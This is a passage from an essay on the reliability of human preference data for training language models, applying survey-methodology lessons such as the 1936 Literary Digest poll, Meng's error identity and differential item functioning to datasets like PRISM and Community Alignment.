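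The paper describes the ratings as coming from different occasions but does not report how far apart they were. PRISM participants took about 70 minutes to complete the whole task. After the opening message, the screen showed two responses from the same model side by side, so some identical responses may have appeared together. A person who saw two identical greetings might have rated them differently because the task seemed to require different ratings. That effect of the instrument would provide little evidence about whether people's views change over time.

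### Do inconsistent annotators change the verdicts?

The paper's most prominent claim is that for 18.6% of prompts, removing inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on whether the prompt is harmful. To measure consistency, the researchers sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy. They rated annotators as more consistent the less their ratings varied within a theme compared with random sets of prompts.

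The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average. The researchers then repeatedly drew panels of five annotators and took a majority vote, treating a rating of 50 as the line between harmless and harmful. Panels from the more consistent half gave a different verdict from panels drawn from all annotators on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11%. Panels from the less consistent half did so on 11 prompts. The two counts add up to 28 prompts, or 18.7%, so the headline figure seems to combine them. Removing the less consistent annotators changed the verdict on only 11% of prompts.

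It is also unclear whether the measure identifies unstable preferences. Li and colleagues wrote 11 versions of each request, from harmless to clearly harmful, and chose mostly borderline ones, so careful ratings within a theme should vary. Someone who gives 90 to everything about children would count as more consistent than someone who distinguishes a worried parent's question from a predator's. A small shift in the average rating can also change which side of the cutoff a borderline prompt falls on.

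Ghafouri and colleagues call it an open question whether removing these annotators, or giving their labels less weight, produces a better reward model. Until someone tests this, anyone who argues for filtering is assuming that more consistent annotators are also more accurate.

### Noise or inattention?

To handle noisy labels, a developer can extend the Bradley-Terry model to estimate each annotator's reliability and give erratic annotators less weight. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that this treats different problems as one. A label that depends on wording still contains some information about values, as long as the wording stays fixed, but a label with no preference behind it contains none. They also point out that the less consistent annotators were more lenient on average, whereas simple noise models assume that errors cancel out.

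Errors that run in one direction are hard for such models to handle. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest one possible source, though they offer no data. Annotators who work for long periods under stress might all start to reward a certain kind of answer, such as a more comforting one. Collecting more labels would not remove this bias, because the annotators would share it. A statistical noise model could correct for it only if the dataset recorded working conditions and included labels from people who were not under stress.

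Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention does not explain annotators' inconsistencies, because these persist among people who pass attention checks and depend on content and wording. They also found that age, education, politics and other traits barely predicted who would be inconsistent, so developers could not use these traits to screen such people out in advance.

This reply is only partly convincing, because attention checks catch people who ignore the task altogether, not those who skim the twentieth greeting of the session. Carelessness would explain the "Hello" ratings about as well as the lack of an opinion does. It is a less plausible explanation for the reactor prompts, where the average rating also changed with the wording. The distinction hardly matters to a developer deciding whether to use the greeting ratings, since neither a careless rating nor one given without an opinion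 contains useful information.

### Ratings, rankings and a three-day retest

Lichtenstein and Slovic's comparison of prices and choices has a close parallel in preference labelling, where annotators may either score each response or choose between two. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected both kinds of judgement on responses from an early open model. In 58% of 500 human comparisons, the choice differed from the one the scores implied.

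That figure overstates how often the two methods picked opposite winners, because it also counts all cases where only one method produced a tie. Mismatches were also more common when the responses seemed close in quality. But the choice of method affected which system looked better. The researchers trained one reward model on rankings and another on ratings, both from an AI annotator, and used each to select responses. When people judged the results by ranking, the ranking-based model improved the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the rating-based model by 5.3. When people judged by rating, the improvements were about 4 and 5 points, respectively.

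*PRISM-X* made a similar comparison within individuals. Participants talked with four models, then both rated and ranked them. They ranked their highest-rated model first in 68.8% of trials, compared with 25% expected by chance. That rate of agreement is a realistic limit on how well anything could predict a person's favourite. GPT-4o, given the same conversations and role-playing the same participant, identified the favourite in 40.1% of trials.

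Preference researchers have rarely asked people the same question again after a delay. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember facts about their users, did so with ten people, who repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices.

| First answer | Preferred the same response again |
|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 (74%) |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 (59%) |
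| All | 51 of 75 (68%) |

The overall figure is close to the 13 in 20 that Converse found over two years. But the sample is tiny, and the gap between strong and slight preferences could easily be due to chance. Some of the changes may also have been to "about the same", which does not count as a repeat in this study. As with Converse's interviews, a single retest cannot show whether everyone had a leaning and sometimes answered against it, or whether some people had settled preferences and the rest guessed.

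Because slight preferences were unstable, the researchers trained and tested their reward model only on the 291 of 821 judgements that showed a clear preference. This gives cleaner labels, but the model's accuracy of 72.8% applies only to those cases.

### Layout, order and wording

Retesting people with the same instrument cannot reveal whether the instrument affects their answers. To find out, researchers have to give similar people different versions of a task. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 Americans to five versions of a labelling task. All five used the same 3,000 tweets and definitions, and differed only in the layout and order of the questions.

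| Version | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

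The one-screen version produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Kern and colleagues suspect it is also the most common in practice, because it takes the fewest clicks. Models trained on its labels were the worst at recognising offensive language. In the last two versions, annotators applied each label less often when it came second, perhaps because they were tired.

Choices between two responses might be more or less sensitive than these annotators' labels for tweets. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested choices, but between clips of a simple driving game rather than responses. A clip can be better because the car collects more points or because the driver makes better decisions. Changing only the question moved people's choices towards one standard or the other, but the effect was statistically significant only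 in some conditions. Training people to apply a particular standard worked better, though the effect did not always carry over to a new task.

The researchers see this as a useful tool, since a developer can phrase the question so that people's answers fit the assumptions of the training method. That is reasonable when the developer knows which standard is right. But the labels are not evidence that the chosen standard is right, because people would have followed a different one if the developer had asked for it.

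AI annotators' labels also depend on how the task is designed. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, had seven language models label the same 3,000 tweets under 12 versions of the task. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, a model's agreement with itself was 0.91 when it repeated the same version and 0.76 across versions. The share of tweets that received a given label typically varied between versions by about 5.7 percentage points for the models and about 3 points for people. Showing the models six tweets at a time lowered the share labelled offensive by 5.9 points, and asking a model how confident it was also changed its labels. Running an AI judge twice on the same version of a task would not reveal these effects.

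### What a forced choice hides

The Moral Machine, an online game from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, shows how a question can create the appearance of a preference. Players chose whom a driverless car with failed brakes should kill. One choice might be between two elderly women and a man with a dog. In 2018 Edmond Awad and colleagues reported on nearly 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Players strongly favoured sparing people over animals, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old. They also leaned towards sparing women, athletic people and people of high status.

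Players had no way to say that such traits should not matter. When a 2020 study by Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray offered people the option of treating everyone equally, most chose it when asked about traits such as gender and status. A forced choice may still usefully show which way people lean, since a car that can't avoid both groups has to do something. But it could follow a rule that ignores personal traits, such as always staying in its lane, and many people would apparently prefer that.

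Suppose that 90% of players think gender is irrelevant and choose at random, while 10% always save the woman. The game will record a 55% preference for saving women. Similarly, if 10% of annotators prefer bullet points and the rest don't care, bulleted responses will win 55% of forced choices. Training can then amplify that small advantage.

A tie option helps distinguish indifference from conflicting preferences. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people compared AI-generated research ideas and could call them equal. Two people gave the same verdict only 44% of the time, but they gave opposite verdicts only 10% of the time. Most of their disagreements were therefore between someone with a preference and someone without one. A forced choice would have made many of these look like conflicts of taste.

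### Which safeguards have preference researchers adopted?

Developers and researchers have adopted randomised order. *PRISM-X*, for example, shuffled the positions of its four models. Bansal and colleagues instead showed their AI annotator each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if its choice flipped. This reveals more, because it exposes an annotator's habit of picking the left-hand response, which random order only turns into noise.

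Builders of preference datasets have partly adopted "no preference" options. Arena lets visitors vote for a tie or say that both answers are bad. In 2023, Meta let annotators for its Llama 2 model mark a response as "negligibly better / unsure", but they still had to pick one. Ties that are recorded may still be discarded later. Bansal and colleagues dropped theirs before training because the standard method cannot learn from them. "About the same" is a different answer from "I can't judge", and Ghafouri and colleagues recommend offering an "unsure" option and tracking how often people use it. But pollsters have found that some people with real opinions choose such options to save effort.

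Varying the wording is not part of the documented routine for building preference datasets, although Kern, Reiter and their colleagues have shown how to test the effects of doing so. Reiter and colleagues cite a 2026 American Association for Public Opinion Research task force that recommends testing AI annotators with alternative prompts and decision rules.

According to Ghafouri and colleagues, the most widely used preference datasets contain no retests, and only small studies include them. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) includes a careful retest, though its annotators rated how similar two responses were rather than which was better. They saw some pairs again after a long delay, with the order reversed, and gave exactly the same overall rating in 16 of 24 cases. The study also included pairs of identical responses to check attention, which received the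 top similarity score in 46 of 48 cases.

Cost is a weak reason to leave out retests. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between the two showings. In their example, five annotators label 2,000 items each at $0.50 a label, so repeating 5% adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. Each annotator would then repeat 100 items, enough to estimate that person's consistency to within about 10 percentage points. They recommend a minimum of 15 to 20 repeats per person, but that would leave a margin of error of 20 points or more, which is too wide to distinguish many people with weak preferences from people who are guessing.

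## Sampling: who is asked and which responses they are offered

A preference dataset can mislead even if every annotator has settled preferences and the labelling task records them perfectly, because the annotators may differ from the people whose preferences the dataset is supposed to describe. Pollsters learned this in 1936, when the Literary Digest collected more than two million replies and wrongly predicted that Alf Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt in the presidential election.

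### The *Literary Digest* poll

The *Literary Digest*, an American weekly, had correctly predicted the winner of every presidential election from 1916 to 1932. In 1936 it posted about 10 million ballot cards, mostly to people listed in telephone directories and car registers, and got nearly 2.4 million back. History Matters reproduces the final count of 1,293,669 for the Republican, Alf Landon, and 972,897 for President Franklin Roosevelt. Roosevelt's share of the votes for the two main candidates was 42.9% in the poll but 62.5% in the election, and the magazine closed within two years.

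George Gallup, whose own poll had picked Roosevelt, blamed the *Digest*'s mailing lists. He argued that during the Depression, people with telephones and cars were richer than average and favoured Landon. Textbooks repeated this explanation for decades. Lusinchi (2012), in *“President” Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll*, checked it against a Gallup poll from May 1937 that asked people how they had voted, whether they had received a *Digest* card and whether they had sent it back. He weighted the answers to match the election result and national figures on telephone and car ownership.

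| Owned | Voted for Roosevelt | Voted for Landon |
|---|---|---|
| Car and telephone | 46.4% | 52.5% |
| Car only | 59.2% | 36.7% |
| Telephone only | 61.9% | 37.4% |
| Neither | 72.5% | 24.6% |

Car and telephone owners favoured Landon more than other people did, but taken together 53.9% of them still voted for Roosevelt. The larger problem was that Landon's supporters replied more often. About a third of those who received a card returned it, compared with about a fifth of Roosevelt's. Lusinchi estimates that Roosevelt would have had 56.6% if everyone had replied. On that estimate, the lists caused 5.9 points of the 19.6-point error and non-response caused 13.7.

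In 1988, the political scientist Peverill Squire had used the same Gallup poll and reached roughly the opposite split, with 11 points from the lists and 7 from non-response. Both splits are uncertain because only 764 people in the Gallup poll remembered receiving a card, and 64% of them said they had returned it, when the true rate was 24%. Lusinchi also had no record of how the people who ignored the card actually voted, so he corrected their answers by the same factors as everyone else's. But both researchers concluded that the *Digest* poll would have picked the right winner if everyone on its lists had replied.

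The magazine had some warning. Chance, Kerr and Palmer show in *Taking the Next Step in Exploring the Literary Digest 1936 Poll* that its 1928 poll overstated the Republican vote in every state, and by 5.1 points nationally. The Republican won that year, so the poll still predicted the winner. When critics raised the problem, the *Digest* pointed to its enormous samples and past successes.

### From quotas to random selection

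Gallup and his rivals Archibald Crossley and Elmo Roper used much smaller samples and tried to make each one match the makeup of the electorate. They gave interviewers quotas, such as a set number of men, young people and people of low status. As CBS News explains, the interviewers then chose whom to approach more or less as they liked, so they could fill every quota and still avoid people who lived up four flights of stairs.

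In 1948 all three pollsters forecast that Thomas Dewey would beat President Harry Truman. According to *The 1948 Presidential Election Polls*, they put Dewey ahead by 5, 6 and 15 points, and Truman won by about 5. Quota sampling was not the only possible cause of the error, and Gallup blamed voters who changed their minds in the last days. CBS News reports that the Social Science Research Council's review recommended replacing quotas with random selection. Lusinchi, in a later article on the polls, writes that the review committee kept the dispute over sampling from becoming the main focus because social scientists were seeking a place in the planned National Science Foundation and did not want to publicise the disagreement.

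The theoretical case against hand-picked samples was already 14 years old. In the 1920s the Italian statisticians Corrado Gini and Luigi Galvani wanted to keep a sample of Italy's 1921 census before officials destroyed the original forms. They chose 29 of the country's 214 districts so that the sample's averages matched the national ones on several characteristics, but the sample differed widely from the country on others. The Polish statistician Jerzy Neyman used this failure in his argument for random selection, according to Brewer's history of survey sampling.

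Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, examined why the Italians had rejected random selection. They had calculated that 29 districts drawn at random would have only about an 8% chance of matching the national average income to within 1.5%. Neyman observed that they had practically ruled out random selection by choosing districts as their unit, because a few large districts make a poor random sample. Drawing many small units at random within each region can produce a good one.

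Neyman's method also lets a researcher calculate a confidence interval, a range that will contain the true value in, say, 99% of such samples. This works because the researcher knows every unit's chance of selection. In a quota sample, nobody knows the chance that an interviewer will approach a particular stranger, so researchers can't calculate a confidence interval without further assumptions.

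### Why size does not cure a biased sample

In 2018 the statistician Xiao-Li Meng published an identity that separates the effect of a sample's size from the effect of how people came to be in it. Suppose everyone in a population prefers either response A or response B. Let *Y* be 1 for each person who prefers A and 0 for each who prefers B. Let *R* be 1 for each person who takes part and 0 for everyone else. The average of *R* across the population is *f*, the share that takes part.

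The survey's result is the average of *Y* among participants, which equals the average of *R* × *Y* over the whole population, divided by *f*. Subtracting the true average of *Y* gives the error:

error = (average of *RY* − *f* × average of *Y*) / *f*

The part in brackets is the covariance of *R* and *Y*, which equals their correlation, ρ, multiplied by both standard deviations. The standard deviation of *R* is √(*f*(1 − *f*)). Writing σ for the standard deviation of *Y* and dividing by *f* gives Meng's identity:

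error = ρ × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × σ

The error is the correlation between taking part and the answer (ρ), times a factor that shrinks as more of the population takes part, times the spread of the answers (σ). This holds exactly for any sample. For example, suppose five people in a group of ten prefer A, and four take part, three of whom prefer A. The survey result is 75% instead of 50%. Here ρ is 0.41, the middle factor is 1.22 and σ is 0.5, and their product is the 25-point error.

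Now suppose that a chatbot has 100 million users, half of whom prefer A, and a million of them volunteer their opinions. If 1.05% of those who prefer A volunteer and 0.95% of those who prefer B do, the correlation between volunteering and preferring A is only 0.005. The error is 0.005 × √99 × 0.5, or 2.5 percentage points. A random sample of *n* people has a typical error of σ/√*n*, so a random sample of about 400 people would do as well. An analyst who treated the million volunteers as a random sample would report a margin of error of 0.1 percentage points, which is far too small.

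Random selection works because it keeps ρ close to zero. In a population of 100 million, chance typically produces a correlation of about 0.0001, a fiftieth of the correlation in this example. In the *Digest* poll, the correlation between returning a card and supporting Roosevelt was about −0.09. The poll's 2.3 million cards for the two main candidates gave an error of nearly 20 points, about the same as a random sample of six voters would give.

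A correlation this small also explains how the choice of annotators can matter even though Orlikowski and colleagues found that demographic traits barely help to predict an individual annotator's ratings. A correlation of 0.005 would be useless for predicting any one person's answer, but it is enough to make a million answers worth only 400.

### The vaccine surveys of 2021

The same problem appeared on a large scale during the Covid-19 pandemic. In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (2021), Bradley, Kuriwaki, Meng and colleagues compared three surveys with official vaccination records. One survey recruited about 250,000 people a week through Facebook. The US Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey received about 75,000 responses every two weeks. Axios and the polling company Ipsos surveyed only about 1,000 people a week, from a panel that Ipsos had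 recruited by contacting randomly chosen addresses.

In May 2021 the Facebook survey overestimated the share of adults who had received a first dose by 17 percentage points, and Household Pulse overestimated it by 14. The Axios–Ipsos estimates were close to the official figures. At its worst, the Facebook survey was no more accurate than a random sample of about ten people.

Both large surveys weighted their respondents to resemble the population. The Facebook survey's weights left out education, which helps explain its error because graduates were more likely both to respond and to get vaccinated. But Household Pulse adjusted for education and was still far off, so the people who answered must have differed in other ways from people of similar background who didn't answer.

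Two researchers who worked on the Facebook survey, Alex Reinhart and Ryan Tibshirani, replied that its purpose was to track changes and compare places. That defence is reasonable if the bias stays constant, because a constant bias cancels out of a comparison. A developer could make the same argument for using one unrepresentative group of annotators to compare two versions of a model. In both cases someone has to check that the bias is constant, but the Facebook survey's overestimate grew as more people got vaccinated.

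### InstructGPT's annotators

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to label data for InstructGPT, and 19 of them answered a survey about themselves. Of those who gave their nationality, 22% were Filipino and 22% Bangladeshi, or about four people each. Nearly three-quarters were under 35. Anthropic's HH-RLHF had 115 annotators, but *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* notes that 28 of them produced most of the comparisons.

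With so few people, even random selection would give imprecise results, and OpenAI did not select at random. Part of its screening test measured how well applicants' rankings of responses agreed with the researchers' own. This is a sensible way to find careful workers, but it also made applicants with different tastes less likely to be hired, so taking part was correlated with the preferences being measured.

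OpenAI's reward model predicted the choices of annotators outside its training data almost as well as those of annotators in it, which is evidence that it had not just learned a few people's quirks. But all the annotators in that test were contractors hired for the same project, so it did not measure how well the model would predict the public's choices.

Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position: Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data*, explain selection bias in labelling much as Meng's identity does. Labels are biased when whatever leads people to take a labelling job also affects the labels they give. In their example, a keen cyclist who is tired of blocked bike lanes may be more willing than most people to label photographs of parked cars, and quicker to see a violation. They expect the problem to be worse for RLHF than for older tasks such as telling cats from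 dogs, because which response is better is often a matter of opinion.

### What PRISM changed

Kirk and colleagues built PRISM, released in 2024, to widen the pool of participants. They recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries and living in 38, through the research platform Prolific. Each participant first described their background and what they wanted from AI models. They then held up to six conversations: two about anything they chose, two about their values and two about a controversial subject. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer and continued with their favourite. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations.

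The participants' backgrounds affected what they asked as well as which answers they liked. People over 55 were more likely to bring up elections and travel, while those aged 18 to 24 were more likely to ask about relationships and finding a job. If annotators write their own prompts, recruiting a narrow group of annotators therefore also narrows the range of prompts.

Model rankings also changed with the sample. For example, Mistral-7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall. Differences like this may be unreliable, both because the regional groups were small and because Ghafouri and colleagues found that some PRISM participants rated similar responses inconsistently.

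PRISM's participants were still disproportionately white, Western and educated, and nearly all the conversations were in English. Kirk and colleagues matched only the British and American samples, 473 people in total, to census figures for age, sex and ethnicity.

Even those samples resemble Gallup's quotas more than Neyman's random draws. Prolific's software fills the quotas, so no interviewer can pick whoever is easiest to reach, but everyone in the sample had already chosen to join a site that pays for answering questions. None of the preference datasets described here drew its annotators at random from a general population. Quotas are a partial substitute, and careful ones can work well, but they don't correct for differences between people who join such sites and people of the same age, sex and ethnicity who don't.

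### Can weighting repair the labels?

Eckman and colleagues suggest borrowing another survey technique, which is to give more weight to labels from groups that are underrepresented among the annotators. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 annotators are under 35, compared with 40% of the population, and that 70% of the younger annotators and 40% of the older ones prefer response A. Without weighting, 64% prefer A. Giving each younger annotator a weight of 0.5 and each older one a weight of 3 matches the population's proportions and lowers the result to 52%. When training a reward model, the developer would apply the same weights to each annotator's comparisons.

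The correction makes the result less precise. The 200 older annotators now supply 60% of it, so their individual quirks affect it more. The 1,000 annotators now give about as much precision as 500 equally weighted ones would, according to a standard formula that divides the square of the total weight by the sum of the squared weights.

Weighting also assumes that the older annotators resemble other older people, and for some questions they may not. A 60-year-old who labels data online for a living is probably more comfortable with computers than most people that age. The *Digest* could have weighted its responses, because its cards also asked how people had voted in 1932. Doing so would have put Roosevelt ahead, but the estimate would still have been far from his actual share.

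Eckman and colleagues proposed weighting but did not test whether it improves a model. They also warn that some crowdworkers give false answers about their background to protect their privacy. Weighting is not part of the documented routine for building preference datasets. Dataset builders have more often selected a balanced subset of their annotators, which in effect gives the rest a weight of zero.

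### Which population should a global product represent?

The *Digest* at least knew which population it wanted to describe, since American law defines who can vote in a presidential election. Nobody has decided whose preferences a chatbot with users in almost every country should follow. Eckman and colleagues ask whether the relevant population is a model's regular users or everyone it affects, and leave the question open.

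These groups can want different things. Ziems and colleagues give the example of a model that helps doctors write clinical notes. The doctors use it, but its mistakes affect their patients, and the patients' families, insurers and hospital managers also have a stake. Ziems and colleagues conclude that there is no formula for deciding which indirectly affected people to prioritize. They suggest asking who has had little say in the design and who is most likely to be harmed.

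Pooling answers across countries raises a similar problem. If a developer recruits 3,000 people in Italy and 3,000 in India and weights their answers equally, Italy has more than 20 times as much influence per head of population as India. Weighting by population would correct this, but India would then largely determine the result. Weighting by number of users would favour countries where people already use the product, and so might never reveal what puts others off.

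Who is asked should depend on the question. Users are the natural population for questions of tone and length because they read the responses. If the question is whether a model should help someone write about a private person, that person's interests also count, and a survey of users would leave them out. No population's preference is the right standard for the dose of a medicine. A single pool of annotators cannot suit all three kinds of question, so a developer should choose the population before recruiting anyone.

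### Responses are a sample too

A poll that left Roosevelt off the ballot could not have measured his support, even with a representative sample of voters. Preference datasets have a similar limit, because annotators can choose only among the responses that a developer shows them. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model writes four secular replies, the annotators' choices contain no information about this difference, and weighting those choices cannot supply it.

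Researchers at Meta tested how common this problem is. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and matched each sample to the country's population on age, gender, education and region. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as a request for a wedding toast, and picked one of four responses to each. The researchers hand-picked three of the responses to differ in values. The fourth was the default response of Llama 3.3, one of Meta's models.

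Most prompts used one of two dimensions from Inglehart and Welzel's research on world values. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values. Whether these dimensions are valid across countries is a separate question. A person's score on each dimension was the average position of the responses they chose. Scores varied widely within each country, but the overall patterns were similar across the five countries.

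The researchers then had 21 models answer the same prompts and used GPT-4o to place the answers on the same scales. In English, nearly all the models' scores fell on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Only 41% of human preference scores were at least as high as the lowest model score on both dimensions.

This figure leaves out every case in which someone chose Llama's default response, so it does not mean that 59% of people disliked what the models wrote. People chose the default 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. Chance would give 25%. The researchers excluded these choices because the default usually leaned towards secular or self-expression values, which gave those values an extra option on the list. That is a fair reason, but many people evidently thought the default was the best of the four responses, perhaps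 for reasons unrelated to values.

Leaving out so many choices also makes the individual scores noisy. About 14 of the 20 prompts each person saw concerned these two dimensions. If they were evenly divided, an average American's position on each dimension rests on about three choices. Even people who chose at random would look quite different from one another after three choices. The models' scores were averaged over all the relevant prompts, so they would vary less. The design therefore probably explains some of the contrast between varied humans and uniform models.

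Stronger evidence comes from the models' responses alone. When a model wrote four responses independently, the set included at least one traditional response only 15% of the time and at least one survival response 30% of the time, averaged across models. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, did not reliably increase these figures. When the researchers instead asked for all four responses at once, with the instruction to "represent diverse values", the figures rose to 60% and 53%. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely.

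### Does a wider choice of responses improve training?

To find out, the researchers paired the opening prompts from PRISM with three sets of responses: ones Llama 3.3 wrote independently, PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and ones Llama wrote to be deliberately varied. GPT-4o played an annotator who always preferred one kind of value, and the researchers trained models on its choices. The table shows results for Llama 3.3 trained with direct preference optimisation, a method that trains on preferences without a separate reward model. It gives how often the trained model beat the untrained one at expressing the chosen value.

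| Value the annotator preferred | One model, independent responses | 21 models, independent responses | One model, deliberately varied responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 50% | 53% | 82% |
| Secular-rational | 51% | 52% | 64% |
| Survival | 58% | 60% | 85% |
| Self-expression | 59% | 62% | 87% |

A result of 50% means that training had no effect. Adding 20 more models barely helped, much as mailing more cards to the same lists would not have corrected the *Digest*'s poll. Asking one model for varied responses helped a great deal. Across four training methods, two model sizes and four values, these responses gave the best result in 31 of 32 cases.

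The experiment shows that models can learn a preference much more easily when the responses differ in the relevant way, but not that people would like the resulting models better. GPT-4o both supplied the preferences and judged the results, and it applied one value more single-mindedly than a person would. Real annotators might also reject a response that fits their values if it sounds like a caricature. Asking for "diverse values" varies the responses only in what the model treats as values, so a developer who wants variety in humour or bluntness would have to ask for it.

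### Who labelled Community Alignment

Meta used this method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons. For the first message in each conversation, annotators chose among three deliberately varied responses and Llama's default. For later messages, all four were deliberately varied.

A data-labelling company hired 3,603 annotators to label this dataset and paid them between $28 and $90 an hour. They were a separate group from the 15,000 people YouGov surveyed in the same five countries, so the national survey is not evidence that the dataset is representative.

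The researchers asked the company for annotators who matched each country's users of generative AI on age, gender and education, and its general population on ethnicity, but the company could not provide them. In India, 69% of the annotators were men and 74% were under 35. In the United States, 77% had at least a college degree. Annotators over 55 had so much trouble with the software that some needed help by video call. All the annotators had to know some English, even those who labelled in Hindi or Portuguese, because the instructions were in English and the company's managers needed to check the annotators' written explanations.

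Meta ran a second round of recruitment aimed at the missing groups, then selected a subset of 2,215 people balanced on age, gender and ethnicity. Education remained badly skewed, with 77% of the American subset holding a degree. The researchers warn against treating the subset as fully representative. They also published the annotators' backgrounds so others can try different weights. But no weighting can recover the views of people who speak only Hindi, because the English requirement excluded all of them.

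## Comparability: whether a question means the same to different groups

A dataset that covered every country could still mislead if people in different countries understood its questions differently. In 2004 the political scientist Gary King and colleagues reported on surveys that asked people in Mexico and China how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. Chinese respondents reported having more say, although Mexicans had recently voted out a party that had ruled for 71 years. The surveys also asked everyone to rate how much say several invented people had, including one who lacks clean water, cannot vote and suffers in silence. Many Chinese respondents rated this person as having more say than they did. When the researchers used these ratings to put both countries on one scale, Mexicans ranked higher than the Chinese.

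### Three findings that people call bias

A group difference is real when the two groups want different things. If older annotators like formal replies more than younger ones do, their labels should differ, and a developer who removed the gap would erase a preference.

Differential item functioning (DIF) is a difference in how two groups answer an item when their members are matched on the construct. An item is one question or, in preference data, one comparison. The Army Alpha test's question about the baseball player Christie Mathewson probably showed DIF, because it favoured native-born men over immigrants who reasoned equally well. An instrument has measurement invariance if it relates to its construct in the same way in every group compared.

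Unequal prediction means that a score predicts an outcome less accurately for one group than for another, or consistently predicts it too high or too low for one group. American college admissions tests, for example, tend to slightly underpredict women's grades. A reward model might correctly predict 75% of one group's choices and 65% of another's. That could happen because the second group supplied little of the training data, even if both groups understood every question the same way.

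### Matching people before comparing them

In 1984 the Educational Testing Service (ETS) settled a lawsuit over a licensing exam for insurance agents by agreeing to favour questions on which Black and white candidates had similar success rates. Its president later called the settlement a mistake. A raw gap in success rates can come from either a faulty question or a real difference in what candidates have had the chance to learn, so test makers following the rule could discard good questions and keep bad ones.

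ETS statisticians adapted a method that Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel had published in 1959 for medical research. The adapted method compares people only with others who did about equally well on the rest of the test.

Suppose two groups of 100 annotators each make 21 comparisons between a warm reply and a plain one. To check one of these comparisons, a researcher first sorts the annotators by their choices in the other 20. The table gives invented numbers for how many annotators call the warm reply more helpful in the comparison being checked.

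| Choices in the other 20 comparisons | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly warm | 64 of 80 (80%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Mostly plain | 10 of 20 (50%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |

Among people who mostly chose warm replies elsewhere, the odds of choosing the warmer reply here are 64 to 16 (4) in group 1 and 10 to 10 (1) in group 2, so the odds ratio is 4. It is also 4 in the bottom row, where the odds are 1 and 0.25.

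The Mantel-Haenszel formula combines the rows. In each row, the researcher multiplies the number in group 1 who chose the warm reply by the number in group 2 who chose the plain one, and divides by the number of people in the row. The sum of these figures goes on top of the fraction, and the sum of the opposite products goes underneath:

(64 × 10/100 + 10 × 64/100) / (16 × 10/100 + 10 × 16/100) = 12.8/3.2 = 4

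ETS multiplies the natural logarithm of this ratio by 2.35, which gives about 3.3. According to *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), ETS classifies values below 1 as negligible and statistically reliable values of 1.5 or more as large, so this comparison would count as a large effect.

Now suppose that in another comparison, 80% of the "mostly warm" people and 30% of the "mostly plain" people choose the warmer reply, whichever group they belong to. Overall, 70% of group 1 and 40% of group 2 choose it. This 30-point gap comes from the groups' different tastes. The comparison works the same way for both groups, so the odds ratio between them is 1 among people of the same type.

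A large odds ratio does not show why the groups answered differently. The warm reply might call the user "my dear", which one group finds kind and the other condescending. Someone has to read the reply and talk to annotators to find this out.

The method also misses misunderstandings that affect every item, which matters for preference data. If everyone in group 2 reads "helpful" as "informative" in all 21 comparisons, their other answers shift too, and the result looks like a difference in taste. Finding this kind of misunderstanding requires outside evidence, such as interviews or King's invented people.

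### Who has checked preference data?

Retests would not reveal the problem either, because people can misread a criterion consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore recommend DIF analysis, factor analysis across groups, and interviews. They note that if two groups want different things, a developer might personalise the model, but if the groups understand the criterion differently, the developer should rewrite the instructions.

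None of the main preference datasets, including HH-RLHF, PRISM and Community Alignment, documents a DIF check. Many could not support one, because it requires people from both groups to judge the same comparisons. PluriHarms could, since all its annotators rated the same prompts. Li and colleagues used those ratings to estimate how judgements of harm vary with combinations of demographic and psychological traits. Their analysis shows that groups rate differently, but not whether people from different groups who otherwise rate alike give different ratings to particular prompts.

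Groups can give similar answers on average and still understand a question differently. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) reports that, across about 23,000 judgements, annotators from different demographic groups supported actions expressing a given trait at similar rates. Differences in how the groups read the scenarios could still have raised one group's support in some scenarios and lowered it in others, cancelling out in the average.

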